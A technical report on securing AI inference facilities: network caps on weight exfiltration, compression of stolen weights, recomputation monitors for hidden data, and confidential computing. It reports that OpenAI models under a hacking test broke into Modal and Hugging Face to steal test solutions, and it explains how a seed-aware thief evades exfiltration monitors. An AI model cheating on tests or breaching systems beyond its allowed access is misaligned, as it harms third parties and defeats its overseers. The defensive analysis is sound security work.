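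Some failures involve no attacker. Guo and Tomlinson warn that faulty chips can make arithmetic errors without reporting them, so a model with intact weights may still give bad answers. Staff can also deploy the wrong model by accident. Facilities can catch many of these problems by running test prompts regularly, and others by requiring a named person to approve each model before customers use it.

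### What the Hugging Face intruders reached

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the site from which many operators download open-model weights, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face concluded that the models had been trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

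Intruders broke into Hugging Face through the software that processes the datasets people upload. They wrote dataset settings that made this software hand over local files, including passwords, and other settings that made it run their own code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they then collected more credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Any facility that accepts customers' datasets or models should treat them as untrusted programs and process them on machines that hold no valuable passwords.

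The intrusion didn't affect the models hosted on the site. The only customer content the intruders accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test and its solutions, and the only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. They gained the ability to change source code, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that a review found no unauthorized changes and that the published software packages matched their expected hashes.

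These findings come from the victim, Hugging Face, though it did bring in outside forensic specialists. An operator that had recorded its models' hashes before July 9 could check the models for changes without relying on Hugging Face. The outcome was partly luck, since the intruders wanted test answers. With the same access to source code, a group that wanted to reach every company using the site could have tried to alter what those companies download.

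Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its investigation only after commercial models had blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A facility that already serves such a model can set up a copy for its security team before an incident.

### Private fine-tunes and adapters

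Customers who train an open model further often produce an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the public model, instead of a complete new copy. In the common low-rank method, two thin matrices stand in for the change to each large one. For a matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns and an adapter of rank 16, that means

2 × 8,000 × 16 = 256,000 numbers

instead of 64 million, or 0.4 percent. At that ratio, an adapter for a 100-gigabyte model takes up about 0.4 gigabytes, and a thief could copy it to a phone in seconds. The operator therefore has to encrypt adapters, restrict who can open them and keep each customer's separate.

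An adapter can also reveal the data that the customer trained it on. Models memorize some of their training data, and Guo and Tomlinson note that it can be hard to prove that a given model hasn't memorized something sensitive. Memorized data is easier for a thief to find when the base model is public. For example, if a hospital has trained an open model on its patient notes, a thief can compare the probabilities that the public model and the hospital's version assign to a sentence about a patient. If the hospital's version assigns a much higher probability, the sentence was probably in the notes.

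The best protection is to keep such data out of training. A hospital can train a model in its style and procedures, using data with names and other identifying details removed, and keep patients' records in a database that the model searches when needed. The hospital can then check the identity of anyone requesting a record. Staff can also delete a patient's record from the database, whereas removing one patient from trained weights may mean training the adapter again.

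### Serving software and other know-how

When everyone can download the same model, companies that sell access to it compete largely on price and speed, which makes good serving software valuable. Suppose a provider rents 1,000 accelerators at $2 an hour, or $17.5 million a year, and has unpublished software that produces 30 percent more answers per accelerator. A rival renting the same number without that software could steal it, serve its existing customers with 769 accelerators, and save about $4 million a year. It could also use the software for later models.

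RAND's study of algorithmic insights covers this kind of know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide the insights into three categories: methods for the main training run, methods for the further training after it, and methods for running models faster or more cheaply. Examples of the third include ways of managing the key-value cache and grouping requests. The table lists selected measures from their five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5).

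| Level | Attacker | Some measures for protecting know-how |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection, private test copies of models |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research, monitoring for unusual behavior |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Separate encryption for each compartment, strict travel rules |
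| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Physically isolated sites, no remote work, nobody in two top compartments |

A compartment is a body of knowledge that only named people may see. The study relies on compartments because know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories and can't all be locked in one place. The experts considered several of the 44 routes of attack feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised software packages. These attacks succeed mostly because defenders are careless, and the weaknesses are cheap to fix.

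The study lets each organization decide which insights to protect, and allows different levels for weights and insights. It gives the example of a developer with level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights (ISL2). A provider of open models would instead protect its serving software at ISL2 and not keep the weights secret. ISL3 makes sense if the software accounts for most of the company's value. ISL4 and ISL5 would be hard to justify, since a state that wants better serving software can get most of it from open-source projects.

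### Chips and computing time

Accelerators are small, expensive and easy to resell, and US export controls make them worth more in some countries than others. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case where they illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 accelerators. Smugglers can get such chips from a data center if staff steal them or if the operator sells old equipment without checking the buyer. The operator should record every serial number, regularly compare the list with what is in the racks, and require two people to sign out any part that leaves. Before selling a server, the operator should check who will use it and where.

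Stealing computing time is easier, because a thief needs only a password. Someone who takes over a customer's account and runs 64 accelerators at $2 an hour from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, uses up

64 × 2 × 60 = $7,680

worth of computing, and the customer may not notice until the bill arrives. The damage can also spread to others. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's models got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal before they reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face found that they had used a third party's hijacked sandbox, an isolated space for running code, as their base for the whole attack.

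Spending caps, short-lived access keys and alerts for unusual use limit the loss. A sandbox that runs customers' code should be able to contact only the outside addresses it needs, which would make it much less useful as a base for attacks.

Attackers can also waste computing time through the service's normal interface, by sending requests that take a lot of computation to answer. A limit on the number of requests doesn't stop this, since one 100,000-token prompt contains as much text as a thousand 100-token prompts. The operator should limit tokens and processing time per customer instead.

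### A baseline checklist

The list covers the computing side of a facility that serves only open models. Guards, power and cooling need protection too.

| What to protect | Minimum measures |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Encrypted connections, padding or batching of streamed answers, short retention of full logs |
| Caches and memory | A separate cache for each customer, clearing of accelerator memory between jobs |
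| Retrieved documents | Searches that run with the user's own permissions |
| Servers | Firmware checks between tenants, prompt security updates, a separate network for administrators |
| Models | Hash and signature checks at download, hash checks at loading, file formats without code, human approval before use |
| Serving software | Fixed and recorded package versions, a delay before routine updates |
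| Private fine-tunes | Encryption, separate storage for each customer, removal of personal details before training |
| Know-how | ISL2 measures |
| Passwords and keys | Multifactor login, short-lived keys, none stored where customers' code or data runs |
| Chips and computing time | Serial-number inventory, spending caps, token limits |

The same facility can leave out several expensive measures that exist only to keep weights secret:

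- an isolated network for storing weights
- limits on outgoing data designed to stop someone from copying a model
- tests in which a red team tries to smuggle out a decoy weights file
- special vetting for staff who can read the weights
- monitoring for distillation
- tamper-resistant hardware modules for weights, which *AI Security Priorities* ranks eighth in importance

A facility that runs only open models should still control who can change the weights, even though anyone may read them. It also can't leave out these measures for a customer's fine-tune that has a dangerous ability no public model has.

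## Limiting how fast weights can leave over the network

The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, as much as 520 million 500-word answers at about 3 kilobytes each. An operator can therefore cap how much data the machines holding the weights may send out each second and still let customers get their answers. An intruder on one of those machines would need a long time to send out the whole model, and the defenders may notice during that time. How well this works depends on how low the operator can set the cap and how much the thief can shrink the weights first.

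### How long a theft takes

The time needed to steal a model over a capped connection is

T = S / (k × f × B)

where S is the size of the weights, k is the factor by which the thief can compress them, f is the share of outgoing traffic that the thief can misuse without anyone noticing, and B is the cap. Suppose that the weights take up 1 terabyte, the cap is 1 megabyte per second, and the thief can misuse 1 percent of the traffic. Without compression,

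T = 10¹² bytes ÷ (0.01 × 10⁶ bytes per second) = 10⁸ seconds

or about 3.2 years. By then the model would probably be obsolete. A thief who can compress the weights 16-fold needs only 72 days, and since open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to eight months, the stolen copy would still be ahead of anything public.

| Share of traffic misused (f) | No compression | 16-fold compression |
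|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.6 days | 17 hours |
| 1% | 3.2 years | 72 days |
| 0.1% | 32 years | 2 years |

The cap alone guarantees only the times for 100 percent. An intruder who used the whole connection would leave no room for customers' answers, so staff should notice within minutes. The longer times depend on how well the operator can spot smaller misuse. Halving f doubles the time, as does halving the cap, and improving monitoring is often easier than lowering the cap.

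### What a public service has to send

One megabyte per second isn't much for a popular service. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, considered a service with 100 million daily users, each generating ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Together they need

100 million × 30 kilobytes = 3 terabytes per day

which averages 35 megabytes per second. A cap of 1 megabyte per second could serve fewer than 3 million of them. Raising it to 35 would cut the 72-day theft to two days.

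Pictures and sound make this much worse. The table uses the study's estimates of what an average user might generate each day and assumes a 1-terabyte model and a thief who can misuse 1 percent of the traffic.

| Daily use per person | Average outgoing traffic | Theft time | With 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 35 MB/s | 33 days | 2 days |
| Plus 1 image | 1.8 GB/s | 16 hours | 1 hour |
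| Plus 30 minutes of voice | 35 GB/s | 47 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Plus 30 minutes of video | 1.3 TB/s | 75 seconds | 5 seconds |

A cap on a machine that sends out video is therefore almost useless. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the systems that assemble the final product, so that the capped connection carries only the language model's output. This works well if the model writes a short description and a separate image generator draws the picture. If the secret model makes the images itself, the operator could send them across the boundary in a compact form and expand them outside, but the software that expands them would be less protected.

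Capping each server's traffic separately is less effective when an attacker controls many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an extreme case in which an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each leaks one ten-thousandth of the model. If every server has its own cap of 1 megabyte per second, the 3.2-year theft takes less than three hours. The operator therefore has to cap the combined traffic of all the machines that hold the weights. That is feasible in one building with a single network connection to the outside, but harder when a developer has copies in a dozen data centers belonging to several cloud companies, because the caps at separate sites add up.

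### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work quickly and well, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues tested how much further this lets a thief compress a model. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the closest entries from a shared table, then partly restores the model's abilities with further training. They compared it with AQLM, a leading compression method for models in ordinary use, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

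| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score | AQLM's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5 | |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8× | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14× | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28× | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5 | |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5× | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7× | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11× | 48.5 | 34.0 |

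The paper's main claim, 16-fold compression with almost no loss of performance, comes from the 1.15-bit result for the smaller model (strictly, 14-fold). That model's exam score fell by only 1.6 points, but its average loss on ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it typically gave the correct next token a third less probability than before. The compressed weights did preserve real knowledge, since a model given the same repair training from random weights scored no better than guessing.

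The 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, but it had only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether larger models lose more from compression or just need more repair training. Someone who had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to pay for the extra training.

The study also suggests that 160-fold compression, to 0.1 bits per weight, may be possible for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. This rests only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, because the researchers never tested what the compressed model could do. Information theory gives a reason for doubt. If the weights were independent random numbers from a bell curve, the average squared error would be at least

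variance × 2^(−2 × bits per weight)

or 87 percent of the variance at 0.1 bits. Real weights have some structure that a compressor can exploit, but it would need a great deal of it to keep the model useful at that size.

How much a thief can compress the weights also depends on their starting format. The study measured compression from 16 bits per weight, but developers already store some large models, such as Kimi K3, mostly in 4 bits. Compressing from 4 bits to 1.15 reduces the size only 3.5-fold. For a 1-terabyte file in 4-bit format, 16-fold compression would leave 0.25 bits per weight, less than half the lowest setting in the table. With 3.5-fold compression, the theft in the first example would take 11 months instead of 72 days. An operator can still plan for 72 days as a safety margin, since compression methods may improve.

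### What compression does to the odds

Brown and colleagues put these results into a model of a theft loosely based on GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. At the top of the ranges they considered, the thief controls 200,000 of the 100 million accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. That makes f only 0.02 percent. They also assumed 32-fold compression and a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, so that

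chance of success = 0.999^(days needed)

For a text-only service, compressing the weights cuts the time needed to steal them from 6,000 days to 188 and raises the chance of success from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent. If each user also generates an image a day, compression cuts the time from 118 days to less than four.

The detection rate is a guess, and it matters as much as the compression. At 1 percent per day, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their model ignores the possibility that a more active thief might be easier to detect. Thirty-two-fold is also slightly more compression than the level at which their small model lost eight points on the exam.

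The researchers tested three defenses. The first trains a model so that its weights have fewer patterns for a compressor to exploit. It made compression 3 to 10 percent less effective, which would add at most a week to a 72-day theft. The second keeps changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer with little computation, but recovering a whole model that way looked much harder.

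They preferred the third, a forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit label in the weights that identifies which server a copy came from and when. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the label survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, the repair training in their compression experiment used up to 1 billion tokens, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the label. A watermark may help investigators find where a theft happened, but it doesn't slow the theft.

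### The hardware cap in the SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware to limit the data leaving each weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that holds the only systems able to read the protected weights. The limit has to prevent theft even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attempt. In the formula, that means setting f to 100 percent. An operator that wants a theft of a 1-terabyte model to take two years, even with 16-fold compression, would need a cap of

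10¹² bytes ÷ (16 × 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1,000 bytes per second

or about 14 million words a day. That is plenty for the written reports of a research laboratory, but it would serve fewer than 3,000 of the text users in the earlier example. The standard gives no number of its own. It tells each organization to set the cap according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects, and lists the right threshold as an open question.

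The standard states the assumption behind the cap, that protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary", and calls for other controls where this isn't true. The assumption is reasonable for the standard's main use case, a laboratory running its best model internally, on a network with no public customers. But automated research could strain it. If 100,000 AI agents each write 50 tokens a second, at about 4.5 bytes per token, they produce

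100,000 × 50 × 4.5 = 22.5 million bytes per second

or nearly 2 terabytes a day. Most of this text would be intermediate reasoning that nobody outside the enclave needs. The standard accordingly suggests removing the reasoning before an answer leaves, combining results, and putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and let less capable models outside carry it out.

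The cap also restricts the operator's own transfers. Copying a 1-terabyte model to another site takes 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second and 32 years at 1,000 bytes per second. The standard requires larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media, protected by guards or other physical safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which normally involves exchanging huge amounts of data, and they ask for ideas on how to do it. Serving a finished model is easier because the operator needs to deliver each new version only once.

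### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

A compromised server can hide data in normal-looking answers, without increasing traffic, by choosing among several plausible next words. Filters that look for strange text catch only crude attempts, so Rinberg and colleagues proposed recomputing the answers instead.

Their method relies on how a model picks its words. The model gives every possible next token a score, and in a common method the software then adds a random offset to each:

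chosen token = the one with the highest (score ÷ temperature + random offset)

The temperature setting controls how varied the answers are. The offsets come from a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the model, prompt and seed can work out which token should have come next. A trusted second server does this for a random sample of answers and looks for tokens that differ.

Honest servers don't match perfectly either. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change with how busy the server is, which occasionally reverses a near-tie between two tokens. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible choices. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide data in those few places. If the checker would accept either of two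 tokens at 2 percent of positions, the thief can send at most

0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token

compared with about 16 bits when nobody checks.

In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues limited the leak to less than 0.5 percent of what an unchecked server could send, while wrongly flagging 0.01 percent of honest tokens. At that rate, a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper limit, and a real thief would probably leak less.

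Checking an answer also takes less compute than generating it. The second server can process a finished answer in one pass, typically at three to five times the speed of generation, and needs to check only a sample. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

### From suspicious tokens to an alarm

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent produces many false alarms in a busy service, which generates billions of tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the 2025 rule as a simple alarm that goes off at the first token it classifies as dangerous. It went off in 98 to 100 percent of honest streams of 250 responses. This is about what a 0.01 percent rate predicts, because the test sets contained roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, enough for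 5 to 11 false alarms each. The alarm also completely missed one kind of attack that used only words the model ranked highly, which the rule classifies as merely suspicious. The 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this tested the crudest way to use it.

The replacement adds up weak evidence across responses. It counts a response as an event if it contains a mismatch where the correct token should have won by a clear margin, which rounding errors rarely explain. The monitor first measures how often this happens on a server known to be honest, and sets q at a cautious upper estimate. The evidence then starts at 1, and after each response the monitor multiplies it by

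1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, and λ controls the size of the step. Suppose that q is 10 percent and λ is 2. Each event multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and each response without one multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest server, the average factor is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If hidden data raises the event rate to 50 percent, the evidence typically grows by half with each response and passes the alarm threshold of 200 after about 13. The real monitor does this for seven margins at once and averages the results.

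Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5 percent for errors in estimating q brings the maximum total chance of a false alarm to 1 percent. The guarantee holds only while the hardware, software and mix of prompts stay the same as in the initial measurement, so a major update requires a new measurement.

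Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor against a thief who doesn't know the seed and one who does. A thief who knows the seed can hide data exactly where honest servers make mistakes.

| Thief | Model | Hidden bits per token | Caught within 250 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the seed | All four models | 0.10–0.18 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
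| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Knows the seed | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor raised no alarms on honest streams. It did worst on the two models with the most honest mismatches, where theft was easier to hide. The researchers estimated the normal rate of each event from only 125 responses per model. A larger sample would allow a tighter estimate and probably help the monitor catch more theft.

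The highest leak rate that mostly escaped detection, 0.046 bits per token, is about 0.13 percent of the 36 bits a token of plain text takes up. If every server leaked at that rate under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take 25 years, or 18 months with 16-fold compression. At the 35 megabytes per second that a large text service needs, stealing the compressed model would take only 16 days, so checking answers makes a tight cap much more effective but doesn't replace it.

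Small secrets can still leak. At 0.046 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 5,600 tokens, or roughly eleven 500-token answers.

### Making the check harder to evade

The operator can reduce the leak by keeping the seed on a separate trusted machine, since the monitor caught every thief who lacked the seed. The operator can also stop showing customers the model's probabilities for alternative words, because the thief's accomplice in these experiments needed them to read the hidden message. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these probabilities and that Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3.x. A thief could still use a slower code that works without them.

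Removing the rounding differences would help most. Karvonen and colleagues describe software that always gives identical results on fixed hardware, which would let the checker require an exact match. A company that uses several kinds of chip and frequently changes its software can't easily adopt this approach. Outputs from commercial services may also vary more than those from laboratory systems. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers diverged at about 5 percent of the points they reached, compared with 0.2 percent for a Llama model on the researchers' own machines.

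The method also requires that the checking server be free of intruders, that the log contain exactly what left the building, and that the thief be unable to choose the seed or predict which answers the server will check. An intruder who can send data around the log defeats the system. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a large one to check, and some versions of it would let a thief get more data out.

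When the monitor finds something, the operator can isolate the server, slow down the accounts involved and examine the machine's software. For stronger protection, the operator can hold each answer until the check is complete, which delays the response.

An operator that serves only open-weight models can use the same check to confirm that its servers run the right model correctly. Karvonen and colleagues could tell within 300 tokens when a server had secretly switched to a 4-bit version of a model. They also point to a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone identified it. Routine recomputation could reveal this kind of fault.

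### What developers report

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights and can block it when unusual volumes suggest a theft. The company expected to eventually set the limits low enough that even a thief who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights out before someone noticed. The announcement gives no figures, so outsiders can't put the cap into the formula.

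In a fuller report, Anthropic called the control experimental and described it as a step toward possibly moving its weights to networks with no outside connection. Setting a limit had already brought one benefit, because the company first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Other developers could get the same benefit by measuring their traffic before they impose a cap.

According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, the company's research systems block outgoing connections by default and allow only approved ones. This restricts where data can go, while a bandwidth cap restricts how much can leave. Using both helps because a thief may be able to misuse an approved destination. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, OpenAI said it was tightening network access across its research systems,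 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Thefts that avoid the cap

A network cap doesn't affect someone who can plug a drive into a server. At 1 gigabyte per second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 takes 26 minutes. An insider who is allowed to carry storage devices in and out could therefore steal the weights in one shift, while a remote intruder under the cap would need months or years. Operators also need locked ports, searches and rules against working alone.

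Copies of the weights stored elsewhere can also make the cap irrelevant. Rinberg and colleagues list development machines, shared clusters for further training, and backup services among the places a thief could steal a model from. Each needs its own protection. Encrypting the backups helps only if the thief can't get the key.

An intruder can also signal through the timing of messages, which checking their text doesn't detect. Sending answers at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths reduce this leak and also protect customers against the eavesdropping described earlier.

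Distillation gets past both the cap and the recomputation check, because it uses only genuine answers.

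## Protecting weights inside the machines

A cap on outgoing traffic slows down a thief who can already read the weights. Encrypting the stored weights keeps some thieves from reading them at all, because a stolen disk or copied cloud folder is useless without the key. But the accelerators can't use the encrypted file either. To produce one token, they multiply numbers derived from the prompt by billions of weights, and they need the actual values to do it. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with data that stays encrypted, would in principle remove the need to decrypt the weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) dismisses it as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

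A readable copy of the weights has to exist somewhere for as long as the service runs. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read it. Confidential computing keeps that copy inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), out of reach of the operating system and the machine's administrator. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that would let someone watch the program run, and it signs a proof of which code is running inside the TEE (attestation).

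### From encrypted file to answer

Pattern Labs, a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular, worked out with Anthropic how to serve a secret model this way. Simplified a little, their design has seven steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The server starts a small program, the loader, inside a TEE. The loader contains no secrets, and the same one can run many different models.
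3. The hardware calculates hashes of the loader and of the software beneath it, and signs them. The signed document also contains a public key that the loader has just created. The matching private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The loader sends the document to a key management service, which checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved ones.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it back. The server passes this message along but can't open it.
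6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model.
7. A user's prompt goes in and an answer comes out. If the user's software encrypts the prompt for the TEE, the server's operator can't read it either.

| Stage | Who has to be trustworthy | What happens if they aren't |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the weights | The developer's staff and systems that handle the original | A thief takes a readable copy before encryption |
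| Building the loader | Whoever writes and compiles it | An approved loader leaks the weights |
| Signing the proof | The chip maker, and anyone who holds its signing keys | A fake TEE passes as a real one |
| Releasing the key | Whoever runs the key service or can edit its rules | The thief gets the key and can decrypt the stored file |
| Decrypting and computing | The makers of the processor and the accelerator | Other software on the machine reads the weights |
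| Answering | Whoever wrote the loader | Prompts leak, or weights leave hidden in answers |

The middle column includes the server operator only if that company also runs the key service or builds the loader. The design assumes that an attacker controls the network, the storage and everything on the server outside the TEE.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A loader with a bug in the code that reads prompts would still pass every check, and an attacker could take it over with a malicious prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that if a developer fixes a flaw in a loader but leaves the old version on the approved list, an attacker can start that version, let it collect the key in the normal way, and break in through the known flaw.

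The tools that build the loader need the same care. In 2016, researchers showed that developers were downloading tools for building such programs over an unencrypted connection, so someone on the network could have replaced the tools. The best defense is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. The developer, the cloud company and the customer can then each build the loader and compare hashes.

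### Where to keep the key

The most convenient place to keep the key is the cloud company's own key service, because it may already be able to check a TEE's proof. It is also the least secure. An attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account can find the encrypted file, edit the rule that controls who may use the key, and have the service decrypt the weights without breaking any encryption. The cloud company could do the same.

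A developer can instead run a key service on its own machine. This removes that risk, but the developer must build the service securely and connect it to the cloud over an outside network. The developer can also run the key service inside the TEE so that the key never leaves it, which RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 effectively require. This is awkward because some TEEs have no permanent storage, and a key service running in one of them loses its key if it shuts down.

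A server needs the key that decrypts the weights only when it loads the model, so a developer can also keep the key service offline the rest of the time. This works well for a model with a few copies. A developer with 500 copies that each restart once a month would release the key about 17 times a day, so its key service would rarely be offline for long. The developer could still check each release against its planned restarts and notice any extra release.

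The size of the weights creates a smaller problem. AES-GCM, a common way of encrypting files, can safely handle about 69 gigabytes with one starting value. For a file the size of Kimi K3, the software needs

1,560 ÷ 69 = 22.6

or at least 23 starting values, and must never use one of them twice with the same key.

### What current accelerators offer

TEEs began on ordinary processors, but the weights of a large model sit in accelerators, which are separate devices. Nvidia's H100 can form its own TEE and exchange encrypted data with the processor. An accelerator without this feature must rely on the processor's TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call that arrangement "not airtight", because the weights travel from the processor to the accelerator unencrypted.

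Large models run on many accelerators, so the links between accelerators need protection too. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts all of these links within the rack, but it relied on Nvidia's account and reported no independent test. Jain and colleagues point out that confidential computing doesn't encrypt the networks between racks, and that one machine without the feature breaks the protection for the whole group. A model the size of Kimi K3 fits easily in one such rack, so its developer can avoid the unencrypted networks by never splitting a copy across racks.

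AMD's SEV-SNP, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Google's Confidential VMs create isolated environments on the server's main processor. *AI Security Priorities* lists AMD's MI300 accelerator with SEV-SNP, and Amazon's Trainium accelerator with Nitro, among the hardware that engineers can work with today. Amazon designed Nitro so that its own staff cannot log in to customers' machines, and NCC Group, an outside security firm, has reviewed that claim. For its Helios rack, AMD has put more emphasis on open standards for connecting chips, while Nvidia has emphasized confidential computing throughout.

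These features slow the service down. Jain and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, put the added delay at about 10 to 20 percent. A 10-second answer would take 11 or 12 seconds. If each accelerator also handled correspondingly fewer requests, a company renting 1,000 of them at $2 an hour would need 100 to 200 more, at a cost of

$1.75 million to $3.5 million a year

to serve the same customers. That is a lot for a provider of open models with thin margins, but very little next to the cost of training a frontier model. Newer chips may do better, and the delay depends on how much data passes between processor and accelerator.

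Most inference still runs without this protection, according to Jain and colleagues. In a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, 18 percent of organizations were using it in production and another 57 percent were testing it. Eighty-four percent reported difficulty checking the proofs.

### Breaking a TEE by opening the server

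Everything so far assumes the attacker comes in through software. In October 2025, two academic teams published attacks that require opening the server. Both teams put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the main processor and its memory. Battering RAM used a board costing about $50 to defeat protections on Intel and AMD processors with DDR4 memory, an older type. TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 and worked with the newer DDR5 memory.

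TEE.fail exploits the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same encrypted text. An eavesdropper can therefore tell when a value repeats and gradually work out secrets from the pattern. TEE.fail used this to recover keys that Intel's hardware uses to sign attestations. With such a key, a thief can sign a proof for a fake TEE, and the key service in step 4 would then send the fake TEE the key to the weights. TEE.fail also showed that this method can undermine the attestation of Nvidia's confidential GPUs, because it depends partly on the processor's proof.

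Intel and AMD answered that physical attacks are outside the threat model for these products, which is a fair description of what they sell. The attacks aren't easy to carry out, since TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. But the operator's own technicians may have both, and the equipment is cheap enough for an amateur to buy, so the main obstacle is getting to the machine.

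The weights themselves are harder to reach this way, because the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory is sealed into the same package as the GPU, with no socket where someone could insert a $50 board. The weights sit unencrypted in that memory even when confidential computing is on, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Instead, the hardware controls who may read the memory. To get the weights, an attacker would need a specialist laboratory or a flaw in the GPU's firmware.

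### Rented and foreign sites

RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 call for TEEs that protect against physical attack. Chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs are meant to stop, so a developer can't reach SL4 just by buying chips that support confidential computing. The data center must add physical protection through guards, shielded rooms and regular checks for tampering.

In a developer's own building, the TEE protects the weights from remote intruders and most administrators, while guards keep people with interposers away from the servers. At a rented site, the TEE still helps, but the developer depends on the cloud company's guards and technicians for physical security. The developer therefore still has to trust the operator, which the TEE was supposed to make unnecessary.

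A foreign site is riskier if the host government wants the model. The government can order the operator to open a server and let government engineers work on it undisturbed for months. If they extract a signing key from one processor, they can use it to forge proofs that look genuine from abroad. A developer should count on a TEE at such a site to stop criminals and curious administrators, but not the host government.

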